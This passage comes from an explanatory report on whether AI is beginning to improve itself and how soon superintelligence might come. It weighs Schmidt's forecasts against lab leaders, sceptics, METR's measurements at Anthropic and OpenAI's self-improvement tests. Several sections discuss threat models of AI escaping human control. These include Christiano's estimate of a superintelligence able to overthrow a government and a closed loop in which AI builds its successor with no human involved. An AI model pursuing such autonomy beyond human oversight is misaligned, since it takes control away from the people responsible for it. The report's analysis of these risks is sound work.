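Schmidt's dates don't seem to have changed when his view of the science did. At the end of the session, Diamandis reminded him that he had said superintelligence would come, "whether it's two years out, five years out, someplace in this next decade". Schmidt didn't dispute this and went on to discuss how to steer superintelligence. That doesn't necessarily mean he agreed, but the summary matches the ten years he had given in July 2025.

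The evidence for the autumn is weaker. The longest forecast in the table, AGI in five to ten years, comes from the Norges Bank podcast. InternetUA credits it to "experts" and took its text from another Ukrainian site, Speka. The forecast has therefore been translated from English and summarized, and it could be Schmidt's own, a report of other people's, or a mixture. Fore and Hindustan Times covered the same interview in English, but they wrote about jobs and management and mentioned no date for AGI.

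The obstacle described in the Ukrainian summary is more convincing than the date, because Schmidt has named it before. According to the summary, AI still can't produce fundamental knowledge beyond what it has learned from. Given every mathematical paper written up to 1902, it wouldn't arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The real breakthrough will come when a system recognises a pattern in one field and applies it in another, for example by using the laws of fluid flow to design a better battery.

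Schmidt had said much the same in the Moonshots interview fifteen months earlier, when he described the greatest scientists as people who carry a pattern from one field to another. Models improved enormously in those fifteen months, and according to the summary, AI had solved ten long-open problems in higher mathematics in a single month. If the account is accurate, he took this progress as a sign that the horizon was getting closer, but still thought models lacked the ability he cares about.

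Schmidt also discussed the timing in an interview with the investment firm Blackstone the same month. Leo Hohmann, who writes a newsletter hostile to the technology industry, reports him as warning that Silicon Valley insiders believe superintelligence could arrive within two years, and as saying that AI systems are learning to improve themselves. Hohmann thinks AI is leading to totalitarianism and mixes Schmidt's remarks with his own alarm, so his paraphrase is a poor guide to how firmly Schmidt spoke. But even he attributes the two-year forecast to insiders, and it matches the San Francisco forecast Schmidt described in March, except that it is a little shorter.

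Schmidt can't have endorsed both October forecasts. A system more capable than all of humanity would be at least as good as the best human in each field, so if superintelligence arrived by 2028, AGI would arrive before 2031. At least one of the two forecasts is other people's, and according to the surviving accounts, both are.

A remark that circulated at the end of November 2026 would be a real change of mind for Schmidt if it were genuine and his own. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) reproduces an X post that quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement is producing gains in intelligence at a rate "so shocking, I can't keep up with it", and that it is "occurring now, this month". The blog entry contains only that post and one other, and gives no occasion, date or interviewer. No recording or established news report has confirmed the quotes.

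The quotation also breaks off at "This is the moment when the slope…". In March, Schmidt used the image of a steepening slope while acting out a scenario of a million AI researchers, which he attributed to San Francisco. If he told the story again in November, a short clip could easily have included the excitement but not the attribution. His clearest statement of 2026 on self-improvement therefore remains "It's not happening yet," which he said at the Abundance Summit in March.

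## Who shares the belief and who disputes it

Schmidt bases his claim of a consensus on what people he knows have told him. Public statements show that he describes the views of AI laboratory leaders fairly well, but also that equally qualified people reject the dates, the method, or the idea that the world will change as fast as the models do.

### The believers and their dates

In 2025 the heads of three leading laboratories all said that human-level AI was near. Wladawsky-Berger quotes their statements from the introduction to the Stanford volume that contains Schmidt's essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI was "now confident that we know how to build AGI" but gave no date. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought a system with all human cognitive abilities was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected what he calls powerful AI in two to three years,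 so by 2028 at the latest. Hassabis and Amodei gave similar dates even though all three men compete for staff, customers and money. They were talking about human-level systems, whereas the believers in Schmidt's essay expect superintelligence within two to five years.

By the summer of 2026 their language had grown bolder. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Altman telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", a word for the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development. Hassabis spoke of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Amodei prefers "the AI exponential", and his company says its model, Claude, could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Axios added that the industry had not achieved full RSI, because people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers.

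Altman is hard to prove wrong because the singularity has no agreed test, but Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, has made a forecast that can be checked. In May 2026 he wrote that there was at least a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Clark says he came to this view "reluctantly" in the passage, which Alberto (2026) quotes in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his odds for 2027 as 30 percent. Clark reasons that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, such as scaling models up, fixing bugs and adjusting settings, and that models already do this well. He concedes that no AI system has yet invented anything like the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

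Anthropic, Clark's employer, makes a weaker claim. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, it says that RSI is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

At a summit on AI agents in Berkeley at the start of August, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both named 2027 or 2028 for recursive self-improvement (RSI), the Chinese financial journalist 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注，核心押注"递归自我改进"*. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said there that RSI was the core investment thesis behind the industry's spending on data centres and that it seemed unwise to bet against it. He also said that today's technology is far from a model that redesigns itself, and that AI revenue can't yet support the spending.

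Google was spending about $200 billion on AI data centres and equipment in 2026. Spending on that scale is better evidence of sincere belief than an interview. It also gives the companies a reason to keep forecasting self-improvement, because investors who stopped expecting it would ask harder questions about revenue.

Some believers don't work at a laboratory. Dwarkesh Patel, a San Francisco podcaster who interviews many of the field's leading researchers, spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still thinks so, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030.

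Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave an earlier date but a lower probability. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system. Schmidt's essay lists unprecedented benefits as one of the consensus's three premises. Christiano takes the consensus's dates seriously but does not share that optimism.

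### LeCun: the wrong kind of machine

Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, thinks the believers are scaling up the wrong design. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs the company AMI Labs. In a lecture at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that large language models are very limited and offer no viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026).

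A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a text. LeCun wants systems that form an internal representation of their surroundings and anticipate how those surroundings will change. He calls his design for this the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA.

LeCun supports his view with a calculation, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text roughly the length of a word. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100, and it is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 115 terabytes through sight. LeCun concludes that text holds only a narrow part of what people know, and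 that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The arithmetic is correct, but the byte counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of what the eye sends is repetitive, because one moment looks much like the next, while a textbook condenses centuries of work. Children born blind receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and still grow up with human intelligence. Developers also train many models on images and have them practise programming and mathematics by trial and error, as Schmidt's account of those fields assumes.

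LeCun's better argument is about what machines still can't do. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with Claude to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader's reply that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. This reply rather supports LeCun, since the teenager spent those years seeing and handling the physical world.

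A believer can answer LeCun more effectively by pointing out that AI research happens on computers. An agent doesn't need to drive to write training code and read the results. If such agents sped up research enough, they could work on driving and robots later. To rule that out, LeCun would have to show that AI research itself requires understanding the physical world, which his examples don't do.

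Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also expects scaling to hit fundamental limits. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used to sound as if he agreed with both men, but he is now harder to count as a sceptic. In October 2025 he told Patel that the industry was "trying to pretend like this is amazing, and it's not". He called the code that models wrote "slop" and said he mostly used them to complete his own lines. Ten weeks later, after developers had taken up Anthropic's coding agent, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

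On 19 May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic to help use Claude to speed up research on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. He presumably thinks Claude has some use in research, but taking the job doesn't commit him to a date for recursive self-improvement. His earlier scepticism was mild. *Between Hype and History*, a review of Patel's book of interviews in American Affairs, describes him as disagreeing with the believers over whether AI would bring the singularity within years or "merely be a trillion-dollar industry".

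### Narayanan and Kapoor: a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor accept that AI models are improving quickly but dispute how soon this will change the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that people can and should stay in control of AI as a tool, and that its economic effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't rule out enormous effects. They also reject scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off, and they regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as incoherent.

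They expect this to take decades because a better model changes little until people have built products on it, adopted them and reorganised their work. Narayanan gave the example of electricity in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam boilers with electric generators, which didn't work. It took them 40 years to learn to send power wherever they needed it and lay out the whole factory around the assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently. Narayanan thinks this reorganisation has not really started for AI, even in software engineering, where agents are furthest ahead.

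In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk cites a failed prediction from 2017 as a reason for caution. Someone who is now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed out of a window at a green field and told him that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

Narayanan has more recent evidence from programming. In September 2026 he wrote that, a year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies and teams have since reached that point, but they ship software moderately faster, it is unclear how much users have gained, and they still need engineers. He expects AI research to go the same way. People will hand over every task they can specify but keep the essential, hard-to-specify work between tasks, so progress will still have to wait for them.

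This argument is harder for the believers to dismiss than the one about factories. An AI company can use its models in its own research without first persuading a hospital or a court to adopt them. But software teams adopt AI about as quickly as anyone, and by Narayanan's account even they sped up only moderately.

Narayanan said in the keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as RSI, makes the future unlike the past. He has also said that full RSI, a closed loop with no people in it, could break the balance between human control and AI. Believers predict that full RSI will happen, and Narayanan doesn't claim that it is impossible. He claims only that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because the obstacles lie outside the laboratory.

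Some people inside the industry accept that last point. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, wrote in August 2026 that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing". He and Narayanan could both be right about the next five years even if the laboratories met their dates. Schmidt would then be right about superintelligence but wrong in his Paris forecast that the entire world would change within a few years.

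### Kokotajlo and Erdil: the gap in numbers

On 27 November 2026 Patel published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that he had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he thought.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over what Erdil calls the software-only singularity. In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, but better AI systems find ways to get more research out of them, which produces still better systems. If the loop continues long enough, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a high probability, and puts it at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.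 He thinks AI research will probably become fully automated in 2027. After that, he expects current weaknesses, such as the amount of data models need to learn anything, to "melt away relatively quickly".

A 20 percent chance means odds of one to four, and a 50 percent chance means even odds. Evidence four times as likely if an explosion was coming as if it wasn't would therefore move Erdil from 20 percent to 50, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. If he started from 10 percent, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely. One benchmark result would probably not be evidence that strong, but a year's events could be. Patel says that the two men don't consider the difference huge. They agree that either figure is high enough that the world needs a plan.

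Patel says that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil predicts that in the same year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. If 2027 ends with good laundry robots but no automated AI research, that will count more against Kokotajlo's forecast than Erdil's.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier conversation with Patel, about two years after ChatGPT appeared, he argued that it would take about 30 years for AI to do literally everything that people do remotely. The two forecasts may not cover quite the same work, but he seems to have moved his date about 15 years earlier. He has also joined one of the labs whose leaders he disagrees with.

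### Who was asked, and what

Forecasts differ partly because of how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation in full was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. The researchers answered before coding agents existed, and their dates would probably be earlier now, but the wording would probably still affect their answers.

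The individual forecasts also cover different events, as the table shows.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 2025 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | 3 to 5 years |
| Amodei | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | 2 to 3 years |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI able to build its successor with no human involved | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Vinyals and Zaremba | August 2026 | RSI | 2027 or 2028 |
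| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Software-only singularity | Over 50% within about three years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Software-only singularity | 10 to 20% over three years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

A system could meet Clark's test without doing every task better than people, because building a better model doesn't require being a good lawyer or plumber. A researcher who doesn't expect machines to master every task until 2047 could therefore accept Clark's forecast. The two forecasts conflict only for someone who also believes that a system able to build its successor would quickly become good at everything else, as Kokotajlo does and Narayanan doesn't.

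Definitions don't explain the whole gap, since Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed while discussing the same event. Much of the rest comes from who is answering. Patel's book, *The Scaling Era*, includes about twenty predictions of when AGI will arrive, ranging from 2025 to 2040. American Affairs notes that the book leaves out LeCun and Marcus, and calls it "a community talking to itself". Many people in this community know one another from university, earlier jobs or house parties, and all seven of Anthropic's founders once worked at OpenAI.

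People who expect AI to change everything have a strong reason to join an AI company, and people who doubt it have a reason to work elsewhere, so a poll of the staff would find belief even if the evidence were evenly balanced. Surveys of published researchers have the opposite weakness, because many respondents work on subjects far from large language models and see new systems only on release, after insiders have used them for months. American Affairs observes that the forecasts ought to be more uniform if they were only marketing, so the spread of dates in Patel's book counts against that explanation.

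### How far the belief extends

Schmidt's label suggests a regional belief, which fits his remarks about sceptical Europeans and a more practical China. Washington is also outside the consensus. American Affairs contrasts San Francisco, where researchers wonder whether they will cure cancer or end the world, with Washington, where people more often talk about truck drivers losing their jobs. Location is a poorer guide to scientists' views. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London, and Narayanan and LeCun have both worked for years in the United States.

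A person's employer is a better guide to whether they share the belief. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all hold some version of it, and Meta's now seem to as well. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI*, a Vietnamese report, says Meta's AI chief expects superintelligence to surpass human intelligence in little more than a year. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to build a different kind of system. Even at DeepMind, Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion in the next three years is unlikely, and Sekhon, the chief strategist, says the technology is still far from redesigning itself.

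The belief is strongest among people who build AI, invest in it or worry about its safety, according to the economics writer Noah Smith, who calls himself agnostic. He was introducing *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, who is optimistic about most technology but expects no sudden explosion. Many people who only use the tools are less impressed. One of Patel's readers asked whether Patel had "a real job" that involved using AI every day, because the reader had one and was not seeing anything of the kind.

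The word "consensus" fits the leaders of a few companies and the circle around them, especially on the claim that AI will take over much of AI research by about 2028. Researchers as a whole don't agree that superintelligence will arrive within five years. There is much less dispute about the longer run. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is only fourteen years away, Narayanan expects a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and Smith thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion first.

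## Whether AI has begun to improve itself

Whether AI has begun to improve itself depends on which of Schmidt's two definitions of recursive self-improvement one uses. Under the loose definition he gave in April 2025, it had begun once computers were writing 10 to 20 percent of the leading laboratories' research code. Under the strict one he has used since December 2025, it had not begun by March 2026, when he knew only of limited laboratory demonstrations. He hasn't explained the change, but a likely reason is that machine-written code soon became common. By May 2026 the share at Anthropic was above 80 percent, so under his first definition the process would have been nearly complete.

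AI companies also define the term differently. Some count any contribution by AI to making better models, while others require AI to do the work fully autonomously, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the article that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. By the looser definition, RSI is several years old and has so far been fairly undramatic.

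It helps to sort the evidence into three grades, according to how much of the work people still do.

| Grade | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Machine coding | Writes the programs | Choose the research, design the experiments and judge the results |
| Supervised research | Carries out whole research tasks, including the experiments | Set the goals and decide which results to use |
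| Closed loop | Chooses the research, carries it out and builds its successor | Supply chips and electricity |

Schmidt's strict definition is close to the closed loop, though it also covers discoveries in other fields. A company could have a closed loop that only refined known methods to train slightly better models. Most people in the industry would call that recursive self-improvement, but it might not meet Schmidt's definition because it would discover nothing outside AI research.

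### Machine coding

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its production systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the shared software, so the figure excludes code they discarded.

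A high share doesn't prove that research has sped up, because checking AI-written code line by line could take engineers as long as writing it themselves. Anthropic therefore also counts the amount of code, and reports that each engineer merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years from 2021 to 2024. It warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

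Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate how large the real gain could be. He finds that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. The gain is smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. One common formula multiplies the inputs to a job, each raised to the power of its share in the work. If code had a one-third share and everything else stayed the same, eight times as much code would double the output, since two is the cube root of eight.

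Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that colleagues at METR disagree. The weak point in his argument is the condition about quality, because people who no longer type their code have less reason to keep it short, and some of the extra lines may belong to tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

### Supervised research

AI now writes code routinely, so the argument has moved to how much of the research it can do. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, which Fortune explains as being able to complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. *2027*, by the newsletter writer therandomarchivist, puts the February figure at under 1 percent and says that by August Claude was at least collaborating with researchers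 on more than 90 percent of the tasks measured.

The rise is steep, but Anthropic is the only source for it, and the company notes that its own models made the ratings. A person still wrote the high-level prompt for the work Claude led. The index also doesn't measure how important the tasks were, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without leading any of the projects that made the next model better.

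OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's research staff now log 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents still worked less time than the people. By mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

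These numbers measure effort, which can be wasted, so OpenAI's other data are more informative about what the agents achieve. More than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI also used a framework from the research group Epoch AI to sort its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agent use grew across the phases between January and August, but agents rarely did the high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI says this coincided with wider use of its coding agent and a larger supply of computing power. Some of the increase would therefore probably have happened without agents.

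Experiments outside the companies' daily work give a better idea of what agents can do with a whole problem. The most favourable result comes from Anthropic, which gave agents an open AI safety problem chosen by people, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. The agents worked for more than 800 hours in total and came close to solving the problem entirely, Business Standard reports. They had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people, though agents can easily be given more hours.

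According to therandomarchivist, researchers published a test in October called RSI Arena, which gave ten leading AI agents a base model and a budget for experiments. A base model can continue a text but can't yet follow instructions. All ten agents turned theirs into a working assistant. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76 percent of the gap between the base model and a reference model that already followed instructions. The agents did real model-building without help, but the task has a known recipe, since developers have been turning base models into assistants for years.

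The agents did worse on open questions. In two case studies published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions that human authors could judge. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the models have improved since. Still, the results fit OpenAI's data, in which agents build and run things well but seldom decide what is worth building.

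OpenAI has since raised its own assessment of its models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that July 2026 release, stated that none of the three new models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. On 17 November, the card for GPT-6.2 reported that the larger of two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra, does reach it, but the smaller one, Sol, doesn't. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in his blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model at that threshold that OpenAI has released to the public, but an internal model may have crossed it earlier.

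In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined "High" as an effect equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reserved the top level, "Critical", for AI research done without people. "High" therefore means less than the category's name may suggest, because people would still supervise the research.

The five tests that support the rating are of the same kind. They ask a model to:

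- find out why a past OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs
- write a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy
- improve an already trained model on a stated task within a budget
- build a model from competition data and rank well against reference solutions.

Astra cut the training time in the third test by an average of 42.87 percent and Sol by 14.59 percent, therandomarchivist reports. Both used short runs on a single type of Nvidia chip, and a trick that works on a small model may fail on one thousands of times larger. Every test also has a number the model can use to judge whether it is succeeding. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too few to give a full picture, but good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model.

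### How much faster Anthropic is moving

If AI is meaningfully improving AI, the models should be getting better faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic gave it internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and computing credit, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

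Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up range from 1.9 times, which METR based on the models' benchmark scores, to 12 times.

| What sped up | Gain | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times | Anthropic's records |
| Output per employee, as of June 2026 | About 4 times | Survey of 130 staff |
| Productivity with the model Mythos 5 | About 6 times | Staff estimates collected by METR |
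| Productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Staff estimates collected by METR |
| Growth in the models' benchmark scores | 1.9 times | METR's analysis of Anthropic's data |

The staff estimates are the least reliable. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said its own research showed how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In the best-known example, a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster when they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR's newer estimates come from interviews and from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, so they probably have the same weakness.

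The estimate of 1.9 deserves more weight because it is based on what the models can do. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

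That alone wouldn't show that AI caused the change, because a company can also move faster by training larger models. METR is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before. It judges that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, and therandomarchivist puts its estimate at perhaps 80 percent. At 80 percent, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, or nearer 1.5 times if AI accounts for only a little over half.

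Outsiders can't check this step because Anthropic redacted much of the report, including METR's analysis of what might slow the process down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and wrote that AI is speeding up the research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

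Mowshowitz expects self-improvement soon and fears it, but he raises a good objection to the trend. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the Epoch index and has now drawn level. Some of its acceleration could come from catching up, or from paying more attention to the abilities the index measures. METR's finding also covers only what METR, quoted by Scripps News, calls "well specified tasks". Developers can train a model most easily on these tasks because a computer can check the answer, which is the reason Schmidt gives for programming and mathematics.

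Anthropic's safety policy requires further precautions once the company observes or expects AI to double its usual pace of progress. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic did not go as far as reporting a sustained doubling due to AI, but estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. After METR's report appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. On 10 November Anthropic revised the documents it had filed for its stock market listing to treat the threshold as reached, having warned in the 2 November version that it might be approaching it.

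These statements conflict less than they seem to. An AI contribution of 1.5 to 1.7 falls short of a doubling, but the policy also applies when the company expects one. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report based on Gizmodo's, describes the change as a reassessment of risk. It finds no evidence that Anthropic has a system that can improve itself autonomously.

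### Google's two answers

In the autumn of 2026, Google's leaders made statements that sound contradictory. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told the *Big Technology* podcast in October that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's Gemini models. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, adds that Kavukcuoglu intends to keep people overseeing the process because he worries about losing control.

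Pichai was talking about the closed loop, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about supervised research. Pichai drew this distinction himself when he said in the same interview that Google has "RSI loops along with AI researchers" in various parts of model development. Two weeks after Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of models and that he expected more of this over the next twelve months, according to therandomarchivist.

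All three describe something similar to what METR found at Anthropic, though the reports of their remarks contain no measurements. Google's heavy spending on data centres gives Pichai a reason to tell investors that progress is speeding up. He has less obvious reason to say that the end state is far away, so that remark is more persuasive.

### What would show a closed loop

Faster progress alone wouldn't settle whether AI has begun to improve itself, because a few hundred excellent researchers directing a million agents might make progress five times as fast as before and still choose every direction themselves. In its May review, METR similarly faulted Anthropic's argument for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. A model could reach the top level of OpenAI's 2025 framework either by being a superhuman research scientist, which would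 show that people had become unnecessary, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running, which would not.

A direct test would have an AI system develop its own successor without human help. A laboratory could give the system a starting model, a fixed amount of compute and no list of ideas, and give a human-led team the same resources. Outside evaluators would compare the two successors on tests that neither side had seen. The laboratory would have to log every human intervention, including decisions to stop experiments, and then repeat the test with the new model in charge. If the system matched the human-led team over several rounds, AI would be improving itself without human direction. That result alone would not show that each round brings a bigger gain than the last.

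RSI Arena comes closest to this design because it fixes the starting model and the budget. But it measures the agents against an existing model, so they can succeed by catching up with what people have already built. OpenAI's logs of how often people step in are another part of the test, and they would be far more useful if the company published them for the planning phase alone.

Research judgment, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, looks like the slowest part of research to automate. A benchmark called TasteVal tries to measure it. therandomarchivist reports that performance has recently doubled about every three months when measured by how much computing the models need for experiments, but takes 14.6 months to double when measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. Both measures matter to a company that only wants faster research, but the second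 matters more for a closed loop of self-improvement, since a system that needs less computing for experiments may still produce a mediocre model.

The people with the most access say that AI can't yet improve itself without human help. McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though METR sees "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, sees the same trend in Anthropic's charts, with AI doing more and more of the research. Thickstun thinks earlier attempts to have models train new models brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

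Schmidt's version would be harder to test than the closed loop, because a system that decides what to learn has no agreed score to improve. Someone would have to judge whether its discoveries were new and worthwhile. The researchers who rejected both of the agents' results in July made that kind of judgment, but on problems that people had chosen.

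## Whether self-improvement would bring superintelligence within years

AI research done mostly by agents would go faster, and METR's figures suggest that it already does at Anthropic. But progress could settle at the higher speed, or slow again once researchers had used up the easy improvements. The San Francisco consensus depends on progress continuing to accelerate, and growth economists have a simple equation for working out under what conditions it would.

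### A model of the feedback loop

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. If A doubles, half the computing will train an equally good model. The training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The nine economists start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why technology grows:

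growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

E is research effort, the number of researchers, human or AI, adjusted for how good they are. The constant k sets the starting speed. λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort converts into progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is 0.5, progress is about 1.4 times as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is well above zero in ordinary industries, from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research.

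In Schmidt's thought experiment, the company's million agents raise research effort, E, about a thousandfold if each agent is as good as a person. If the speed of progress scales as E^λ, the gain depends on λ, which nobody has measured well, so the values here are illustrations. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes about 32 times faster, and a year's worth takes 11 or 12 days. If λ is 0.1, the same million agents only double the speed.

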